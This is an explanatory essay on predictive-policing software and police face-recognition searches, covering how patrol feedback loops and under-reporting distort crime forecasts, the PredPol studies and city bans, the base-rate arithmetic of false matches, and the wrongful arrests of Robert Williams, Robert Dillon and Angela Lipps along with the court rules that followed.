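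Reported incidents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. If discovered and reported incidents carry equal weight, the urn settles where the first area's share of patrols equals its share of new records, which is about 59.9 percent by Ensign and colleagues' equation. The first area then adds half of 3.69 from public reports (1.845) and half of 3.69 × 0.599 from discoveries (1.105), for a total of 2.950 a day. The second area adds 1.410 and 0.565, for a total of 1.975. Since 2.950 is 59.9 percent of all new records, the forecast stays at that share. It remains wrong by about three points, but the error does not keep growing.

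Even equal weights may overstate the role of patrols for many crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6 percent. The table applies the same equation to that case and to a second pair of areas from Ensign and colleagues, who compared the first area with a randomly chosen one that had 2.36 incidents a day.

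| Records that feed the model | First area's share, against the second | First area's share, against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| (Right share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discovered incidents only | 100% | 100% |
| Both kinds, equal weight | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Both kinds, 6% discovered | 57.1% | 61.6% |

With 6 percent discovered, the error is about half a point. So the strength of the loop depends heavily on the type of crime. Victims report burglaries, but officers have to discover most drug offences themselves because buyers rarely report them.

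### Discarding records to repair the forecast

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a repair that only filters the records going into the software, so it needs no access to the code. When officers discover an incident in one area, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If A gets 90 percent of the patrols, the department throws away 90 percent of the incidents officers discover in A but only 10 percent of those they discover in B.

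Let *p* be A's share of patrols. The chance that a day adds a record for A is *p* (the officer goes there) times A's crime rate times 1 − *p* (the department keeps the record). For B, it is 1 − *p* times B's crime rate times *p*. Both include the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the records build up in proportion to the true crime rates. Reported incidents don't need this thinning because they don't depend on where the officer went. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol's actual algorithm in simulated years, its forecasts fluctuated around the right shares but remained noisy.

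The repair assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol and that the public also reports it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against the second assumption and say that their solution might fail if it doesn't hold. The repair also requires knowing which incidents officers discovered. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) examined records from Plainfield, New Jersey, that did not show whether an incident came from an officer on patrol or from the public. A department with records like these could not apply the filter.

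### Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore

The drug figures for Oakland came from Lum and Isaac, who needed an estimate of crime that did not depend on the police. They combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a 2011 national survey of drug use. They estimated that people used drugs at a fairly even rate across the city, but police had made most of their drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where residents are largely poor and non-white. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

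Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This disparity came from the old records, before any feedback. To simulate feedback, they raised the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and the algorithm increasingly concentrated its predictions on the places it had already picked. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but doesn't measure how much they find in practice.

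PredPol replied that it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its predictions. HRDAG, Lum and Isaac's research group, answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative once patrols found additional crime. That is true, but according to the urn equation, the distortion is small if nearly all the records come from the public.

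But relying on public reports creates its own bias. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated a PredPol-like system in Bogotá, Colombia, that learned only from victims' reports. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of victims who reported crimes to the police ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others. Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes, and had the model choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

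The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the survey and the lowest rate of reporting. The model gave it only 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, got 126.1 percent. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. A simple moving average produced similar errors, which suggests that the data caused them, not the algorithm.

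One correction is to divide each forecast by the district's reporting rate. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, most districts got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because a district's rate does not show which streets the missing crimes happened on. Few cities have even district-level reporting rates. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each region's records with those of similar regions to flag unusual reporting, but not to estimate the missing crime.

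In the United States, it is hard to predict whom uneven reporting would hurt. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults between Black people, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. If this holds for other crimes, police records would exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods relative to White ones, even if officers recorded nothing on patrol.

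The usual alternative to predictive software is hot-spot policing, in which analysts map past crimes and send officers to the areas with the most. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using real crime records from Baltimore. Each method placed 40 or 400 officers a day for 300 simulated days. If a neighbourhood had *k* officers, they detected each crime there with a probability of 1 − 0.5^*k*, so on average one officer detected half of the crimes and three detected seven eighths. In half of the settings, the next day's forecast used only the detected crimes, and in the other half it also used a random 40 percent of all crimes to represent public reports.

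Over the whole period, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in six it came closest to policing Black and White neighbourhoods equally relative to their crime. But its results got worse with time. Patrols became less evenly distributed among neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with three under a version of hot-spot policing that used a year or more of records. By the last day, that version was detecting the most crime in six settings. A city that tested PredPol for a few months might therefore reasonably choose it and later regret it.

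The direction of the bias also changed with the data, so the loop did not always harm the same people. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when they used all crimes. Canton and Mount Vernon were among those it then over-policed most often. However, the simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes, so it cannot detect any over-policing that those records already conceal. It also applies one reporting rate to the whole city and assumes that patrols never deter anyone.

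Feedback loops in policing are older than machine learning. Hot-spot policing had them too, since people also tend to take records at face value. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* that officers who ignore how their data came about can fall into the same self-reinforcing cycle without any software.

### The Los Angeles trial

The main field evidence about racial bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers got a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had spare time on duty. A random draw decided whether PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

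In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on the other days. They found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and White people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division did not rise on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third.

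Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but randomisation gives the result some weight regardless of who did the analysis. A bigger limitation is that the study compared the algorithm with analysts' maps. If those maps were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would show no difference, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell from their study whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest.

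The trial did not test for long-run feedback, and its design would probably have hidden it. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so the algorithm and the analysts presumably worked from the same growing set of records. If patrols on algorithm days distorted those records, they distorted the maps for both kinds of day, and the effect would cancel out in the comparison. Researchers would have to assign whole areas at random to the algorithm or to analysts and follow them for years to detect it.

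Patrols may also deter crime, which would reduce the number of new records and make the loop work in the opposite direction. The evidence for this is mixed. In the Los Angeles trial, at average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent when officers used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent when they used the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction, and one in Pittsburgh that found serious violent crime down by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones. Officers in Pittsburgh made four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. If that is typical, such patrols generate too few arrest records to drive a runaway loop.

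### Forecasts in everyday use

For years, outsiders had no actual PredPol forecasts to study, until reporters found millions of them on an unsecured server. The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million forecasts from 38 American cities and counties. The most heavily targeted neighbourhoods tended to have more Black, Latino and poor residents than the rest of each jurisdiction. In 20 of the 38 places, most White residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven.

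These figures compare forecasts with where people live rather than where crime happens, so they show a disparity but not how much of it was over-policing. They also do not measure what officers did. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day, perhaps because officers were already patrolling those areas or because they ignored the forecasts.

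Police in Plainfield seem to have ignored the software's predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and that the department insisted even these visits were coincidences. A captain said he did not believe they had used the software often, "if at all". Because the predictions did not direct patrols, they did not affect the data the software learned from, and any errors in them did little harm beyond the subscription fee of $20,500 for the first year.

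Because so few patrols followed the forecasts, Plainfield was a good place to measure their accuracy. The Markup checked 23,631 of them against crime reports from February to December 2018. Only 0.6 percent of the forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault matched a reported crime in the right place and shift. For burglary it was 0.1 percent. These rates make the software look worse than it was, because it made 5,766 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault and Plainfield recorded only 139 such crimes in that time. If it had predicted each of those crimes once, only about 2.4 percent of the predictions would have been correct. The share of reported crimes it predicted is more informative. Of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered, it predicted 34, or one in ten. This is still poor for software that produced 80 predictions a day in a city of 54,000 people.

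Where officers do follow the forecasts, extra policing can do serious harm. The Markup cites a study in which heavier policing of New York hot spots lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. In another, boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later. If the stops caused that behaviour, over-policing can create some of the crime that later seems to justify it. Filtering the records would not correct this, because the crimes would be real.

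### How cities stopped using it

Santa Cruz, California, began a predictive policing pilot in 2011, suspended it six years later when a new police chief, Andy Mills, took over, and banned the practice in June 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). Mills supported the ban and told KQED, a public broadcaster, that predictive policing had put officers in conflict with communities.

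Los Angeles took longer to stop. Its trial began in November 2011, and Lum and Isaac published their warning in 2016. In 2018 a campaign group asked for an official review, and the police commission held a special meeting in July, as the Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* records. The department had still learned little about whether PredPol worked, as MuckRock reported in *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. It stopped using PredPol in April 2020, but Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, reported that the replacement shared many of the same flaws.

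Other police departments gave up predictive policing tools for various reasons. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists several of these departments. Hagerstown cancelled its $15,000-a-year service in 2018 after a study found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the data and the predictions. Pittsburgh suspended its programme in June 2020, and New Orleans passed a ban that December. Oakland followed in January 2021 and became the largest city to ban the practice, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Hagerstown is the only one of these places where a check of the data appears to have prompted the decision. In most of the others, public pressure, a new chief or disuse played a larger part.

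By 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders had calculated that the software, if used in Indianapolis, would have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. The team found an adjustment that reduced the disparity but made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The company's chief executive told The Markup that it had not adopted the change, because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods", and had not given the study to its police clients. People in areas with a lot of crime do want protection, but without the study the clients could not weigh this trade-off for themselves.

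PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code, but it had already acquired HunchLab, another crime-prediction product, in 2018. Police continued to use such tools after PredPol, and in 2026 Semsar and colleagues wrote that Baltimore was using more AI in law enforcement than before.

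European Union law is stricter about predictions of who will commit a crime than about predictions of where. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and it generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's. It comes closer to covering the "heat list" of about 400 people that Chicago police compiled from arrest and location data. Lum and Isaac recount that in late 2013 the list led a police commander to visit Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, and warn him against committing any further crimes. Whether the Act would ban such a list depends on what else the police relied on.

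### When repeated retraining settles

Crime forecasts are one example of predictions that change what they predict. In *FairSense* (2025), She, Biswas and colleagues describe another, in which a bank's software rejects an applicant with a low credit score. The applicant tries other lenders, whose credit checks lower the score further. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their theory, the source of the data depends on the model's parameters, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is fixed. Releasing a new model therefore changes the data on which its makers will train the next one.

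Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens if a model's makers keep retraining it on the latest data. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The urn's 59.9 percent is a stable point of this kind.

Suppose residents of a neighbourhood report 10 incidents a month, and for each incident forecast, the police send enough patrols to discover another 0.5. If the first forecast is 10, the police record 15 incidents. The next forecast is 15, which leads to 17.5 records, then 18.75, and so on towards 20. The numbers level off there because a forecast of 20 produces 20 records. If each forecast incident led to one or more discoveries, the numbers would grow without limit.

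More generally, Perdomo and colleagues find that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model's parameters. γ and β describe the error measure that training minimises: γ is how strongly it curves around its lowest point, and β is how abruptly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. In the example, with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the forecast settles.

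The guarantee of convergence requires the data to respond smoothly to the model. A daily list of 20 boxes does not meet this condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can move a box from 21st place to 20th and bring it a patrol. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed for PredPol as police departments used it.

A stable forecast can still be bad. Suppose a second neighbourhood also reports 10 incidents a month, but people there commit offences indoors, so each forecast incident leads to only 0.1 discoveries. The forecast for this neighbourhood settles at about 11. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the forecasts, the first neighbourhood gets almost twice as many as the second, although their residents report the same amount of crime. Retraining will never change the forecasts, because both match the records exactly.

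## How a wrong match becomes an arrest

A bad face-recognition search can put one particular person in jail, rather than spreading harm over a neighbourhood as a bad crime forecast does. Officers can ignore the software in both cases. American police rules generally treat a face-search result as a lead to investigate, and a judge must sign an arrest warrant. Police have still repeatedly arrested people whose main link to the crime was that software found their faces similar to the culprit's.

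### From a camera image to a list of faces

Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, after a facial recognition search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, explains how these searches work in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, which often comes from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It then compares this template with the template of every face in a database, gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the faces that score highest. Each listed face is a candidate match, which means that the software ranks it as similar to the face in the probe image but has not identified the person.

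Developers train facial recognition software to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for different people. Similarity is therefore a proxy for identity, and usually a good one. But if the culprit is not in the database, every candidate, including the most similar, is someone else.

A setting determines whether the search can come back empty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these products, distinguishes between "identification" and "investigation" searches (NIST, 2021). An identification search returns only faces that score above a threshold, so it may return none. An investigation search has no threshold and returns the most similar faces, even if the resemblance is poor.

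The score is also easy to misread. It measures how similar two templates are, on a scale that differs between products, so a score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that the pictures show the same person.

### How many candidates are wrong

Suppose police search a database of 10 million faces with software whose false-match rate is one in a million, meaning that it wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different people. They should expect 10 wrong candidates. If the culprit is in the database half the time, and the software finds 95 percent of the culprits who are in it, the average search also produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correct candidates. Over many searches, 0.475 out of every 10.475 candidates are correct, so a candidate picked at random has about a 4.5 percent chance of being the culprit.

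This assumes that each person is in the database once, that every innocent face is equally likely to match, and that police have no other information. In practice, officers tend to start with the highest-ranked face, which is more likely to be right than the others, and they can rule out candidates who were too young or in prison. The 4.5 percent is therefore how much a place on the list should count as evidence before anyone investigates, not an estimate of how often police get the right person. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, made a similar guess from experience when he said that the technology used alone would misidentify people 96 percent of the time.

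Vendors often advertise their miss rate, the share of people in the database whom a search fails to find. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Using that rate in the example raises the chance that a candidate is right from 4.5 to only 4.8 percent, because the search still returns the 10 innocent people. The false-match rate matters far more. If police set a stricter threshold, with one false match in 100 million comparisons, and still found 90 percent of the culprits in the database, they would expect an average of 0.1 wrong candidates and 0.45 right ones, so a candidate would be right about 82 percent of the time.

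Face recognition products have become very accurate on good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that its algorithm had come first in most of the scenarios in NIST's latest tests, which include a search of 12 million identities. That ranking shows only that the algorithm beat its rivals on the pictures NIST used. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), which reported on an earlier round, cautioned that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots, for which people had cooperated with an attendant. Security cameras tend to film people from above, in poor light and with hats on.

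The false-match rate also varies between groups of people. NIST reported in 2019 that false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans, with rates differing by up to a factor of 100 between countries. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), lawyers for Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, cite this report to argue that the software is up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black people than White men, but the passage they quote compares countries. NIST's results for Rank One Computing, one of the suppliers that the city's contractor recommended, are more relevant to Detroit. NIST tested two of the company's algorithms, and both misidentified Black people far more often than White people.

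NIST also found some search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives, so the bias depends on the product. Its report is seven years old and did not cover surveillance images. In the example above, a false-match rate ten times higher would mean 100 wrong candidates per search, and a given candidate's chance of being right would drop to about 0.5 percent.

### Why a line-up adds so little

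Police often check a candidate by asking a witness to choose from six photographs, the candidate's and five others. If they suspected the person for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a car parked near the scene, the witness's choice adds new evidence. A face search, however, selects people for their resemblance to the culprit. An officer chooses the other five photographs, the fillers, to look like the candidate, so they usually look less like the culprit than the candidate does. Even a witness with a good memory may therefore pick an innocent candidate.

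Suppose, hypothetically, that a witness picks the real culprit 80 percent of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, and an innocent lookalike chosen by software 60 percent of the time. If the software's candidate has a 4.5 percent chance of being guilty, being picked by the witness raises that chance to only about 6 percent. It would rise to about 27 percent if the witness were as unlikely to pick an innocent lookalike as an ordinary innocent suspect.

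An officer who treats the line-up as independent confirmation will be far too confident in the match. According to the ACLU complaint for Dillon, in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests, police showed a witness a line-up and the witness picked the lookalike.

### Three arrests

| | Search result | Arrest | Release | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | 11 March 2019 | 9 January 2020 | About 30 hours later | Settlement, June 2024 |
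| Robert Dillon | 15 December 2023 | 26 August 2024 | The next day, on bond | Lawsuit pending |
| Angela Lipps | By early July 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 24 December 2025 | Lawsuit pending |

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. According to Williams's lawyers, police did nothing about it for five months and then sent a blurry still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police. The state police sent back a report that named Williams, with a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The matching photo came from his expired driving licence. The state also had his current licence photo, but it had not come up as a likely match, which should have made the detective suspicious.

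A salesperson had talked to the thief in person for about 25 seconds. But Shinola did not want to make its staff appear in court, so the detective showed the line-up to a security consultant who had only watched the video. Another detective had already told her that face recognition had found a match. She compared the photographs with a still from the same footage and picked Williams. The warrant request omitted the fact that she was not an eyewitness. The sergeant who approved it worked in timekeeping and had no experience of investigations, and a magistrate authorised the warrant on 25 August 2019.

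In September the department banned face-recognition searches for non-violent thefts. The ban did not cancel the warrant already in circulation, and four months later officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters.

In Dillon's case, police were looking for a man who had tried to get a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him on 2 November 2023. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance video on a computer screen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office probably used those photos for its search, according to the ACLU complaint. A sergeant there emailed the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that there was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. As far as Dillon's lawyers know, the email did not mention any other candidates or their scores. The state database that Jacksonville police can search, known as FACES,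 held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At one false match per million comparisons, searching it would produce about 38 false matches.

O'Connell soon had evidence against the match. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When O'Connell phoned him, Dillon denied everything and mentioned a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The manager still picked Dillon's photograph and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". O'Connell left the phone call, the distance and the licence-plate search out of the warrant application. Dillon's lawyers allege that he also did not get the restaurant's mobile-order records, which might have named the real customer.

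Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, 59 days after the arrest. Dillon had borrowed money for his bond, paid a lawyer several thousand dollars and missed about a month of work during the best part of the crab season. Clearing the arrest from his record took almost a year, and his mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened. The police promoted O'Connell to corporal that December.

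These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. But another such case involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office became public in June 2026. The office had arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for car theft after an incorrect search result, brought him to Florida and held him for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges. Sheriff T.K. Waters has said that if an officer came to him with a face-recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office."

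Angela Lipps spent much longer in jail. Someone had used a fake identity card to commit bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota, in April and May 2025. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through face-recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. According to her complaint, summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she differed from the woman on the banks' cameras in build, facial features and tattoos.

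Local officers in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July, and she reached the jail in Fargo on 30 October, according to a Fargo police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). She was released on 24 December after 163 days in jail, 108 of them in Tennessee. The match led to her arrest, but it may not explain every day she spent in jail, because her own complaint acknowledges that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from unrelated earlier offences. Many accounts say she spent six months in jail because of the match, which is roughly right about the time but simplifies the cause. In North Dakota a judge set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay.

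The police and Lipps's side also disagree about when detectives knew she was in jail. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his department did not know until 5 December. But Kramer reported in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that six Fargo detectives received an email about the arrest in July. Lipps's lawyer told police about her alibi on 12 December, and bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Police interviewed her a week later, and the charges had been dropped by 23 December.

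By the time she got out, Lipps had lost her home, her car and her dog. The dismissal was "without prejudice", which allows prosecutors to charge her again, and in March Zibolski still would not say whether she had been involved. Police then admitted errors in the investigation but refused to apologise (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI*, 2026). In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

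Her case also shows that a department's rules can fail to cover the searches its officers rely on. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, a chapter of its policy manual, tells officers to explain why they need a search and to document the request. Zibolski said his department had no face-recognition software of its own. Another town's police had run the search that produced the lead to Lipps, so a rule about how Fargo officers request searches would have done little to protect her.

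### What courts have required

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city also accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the rules, several of which directly address what went wrong in his case.

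Detectives need independent and reliable evidence connecting a person to the crime before they can hold a line-up based on a face-recognition lead. A lead and a line-up together are never enough for a warrant, and two supervisors must approve a warrant request. Nobody may tell the witness that software found a match. The line-up must show one photograph at a time and may not include the picture the software matched. Analysts must record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up. In Williams's case, that record would have shown that the search missed his current licence photo. Prosecutors get these records if police charge anyone in the case.

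The city also had to review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about any that had no other evidence apart from a line-up. Otherwise, people who pleaded guilty or could not afford a good lawyer might never learn how police had found them.

Elsewhere courts are deciding the question case by case. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, over being arrested in 2024 on a charge of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that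 someone has committed a crime. He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law.

The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did anything wrong, and he denies wrongdoing. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it would amount to a violation. The newsletter article *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software also returned the Facebook profile of a different man. If accurate, this would hurt Kilmer's defence, because at least one of the two candidates had to be wrong. The lawsuit does not explain why he chose Osorio.

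Relying on a face recognition search can also damage a prosecution. Police in Ohio used a result from Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs from the internet, to help obtain a warrant to search the home of a murder suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert. They found a handgun there. The trial judge ruled the warrant invalid and excluded the evidence, and prosecutors appealed, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. If Tolbert was guilty, a day or two spent corroborating the match might have kept the evidence admissible.

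### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. O'Connell's refusal to believe Dillon looks like an example. But detectives also keep pursuing suspects despite contrary evidence when no computer suggested them, so a single case cannot show that the software was the cause. Experiments can separate the influence of a suggested answer from the difficulty of the task.

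People often make mistakes when they check the matches that face recognition software suggests. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, the psychologist David White and colleagues (2015) showed people lists of candidates that software had drawn from a passport database and asked whether any of them was the person in a new photograph. For adult faces, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers who used the software daily did no better than students. Specialist examiners were more accurate by 20 percentage points but still made many mistakes.

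People then lean towards the answer they have been given. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. Some pairs carried a label giving an earlier decision, "same" or "different". The labels moved the ratings by about one step on the response scale. They changed how much resemblance people wanted before calling a pair a match, but did not make people worse at telling faces apart.

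The effect was the same size whether the volunteers thought a computer or a person had made the earlier decision. This weakens the idea that reviewers defer more to machines than to people, at least for faces. It also suggests that anyone told of a match before looking at the photographs will be easier to convince, as the consultant in Williams's case may have been. The volunteers had nothing at stake. A detective might be more careful because he has to swear to a warrant, or less careful because he is under pressure to close the case.

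In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee such systems. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies make matters worse because the promise of it lets agencies adopt flawed software and shifts the blame to the employee at the end of the process. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit both for public approval.

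Jacksonville Beach's written policy fits his description. It tells officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search result, but Dillon's lawyers say it does not explain what such a determination requires. An officer could reasonably think that a line-up would be enough.

But Green's argument does not rule out every human check. In the experiments, people took a second look at the same faces, which is the kind of review most likely to repeat the software's mistake. The Detroit rules require evidence unrelated to the face. Looking like the thief does not make an innocent person's phone location or bank records more likely to incriminate them. It would be useful to know how many leads Detroit's detectives have dropped for lack of such evidence since 2024, and how many of the people identified in those leads later turned out to be innocent.

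### What police get from the searches

Police use face recognition because it gives them leads they would not otherwise have. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in 2019 that his detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. Those arrested presumably included some dangerous people whom police would never have found by other means. A witness's memory or an anonymous tip can also send police to the wrong person, and a ban on face recognition would leave detectives relying more on both.

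Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watch list, has produced very few false alerts in some places. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces and reported 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. These results are good evidence that the technology can work with a strict threshold and a short list, but they cannot be applied directly to searches like Dillon's, which compare one bad picture with millions of faces. An officer in London can also stop the person and check the match within minutes, whereas Lipps was more than a thousand miles from the detectives who wanted her.

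Searching mugshots instead of driving-licence photos does not make a match more reliable, and FACES contains both. Fortune (2023) reported that defenders of American searches have argued that most of the images are mugshots, which may reassure people who have never had one taken.

Nobody has a reliable national count of searches or errors. The known wrongful arrests are mostly those that led to lawsuits or news reports. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* described Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police had jailed for six months, as the fourteenth known case. She was arrested in June 2021, but her arrest did not become public until April 2026. Three months later, Dillon's complaint gave a count of 15, but its list of names did not include Osorio, so the true number is higher. Even an exact count would not give an error rate without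 the number of searches. O'Neill's figures include searches and arrests, but not how many of the 998 people were guilty.

### Is the software to blame?

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It said liability for an arrest based solely on a search result rests with whoever made the arrest. Dillon named the office in his original lawsuit, but his amended complaint does not list it as a defendant.

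There is a good case that the false arrests are old-fashioned bad police work, and that it is a mistake to class them as harm from machines that people cannot control. The software found similar faces, as it was supposed to. The report in Williams's case carried a warning to the detective in capital letters, and under Florence's policy, as under Jacksonville Beach's, search results were only leads. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) has a template policy with the same principle. An officer who ignores an alibi and leaves it out of a warrant application is at fault, whether the name came from the software or a neighbour.

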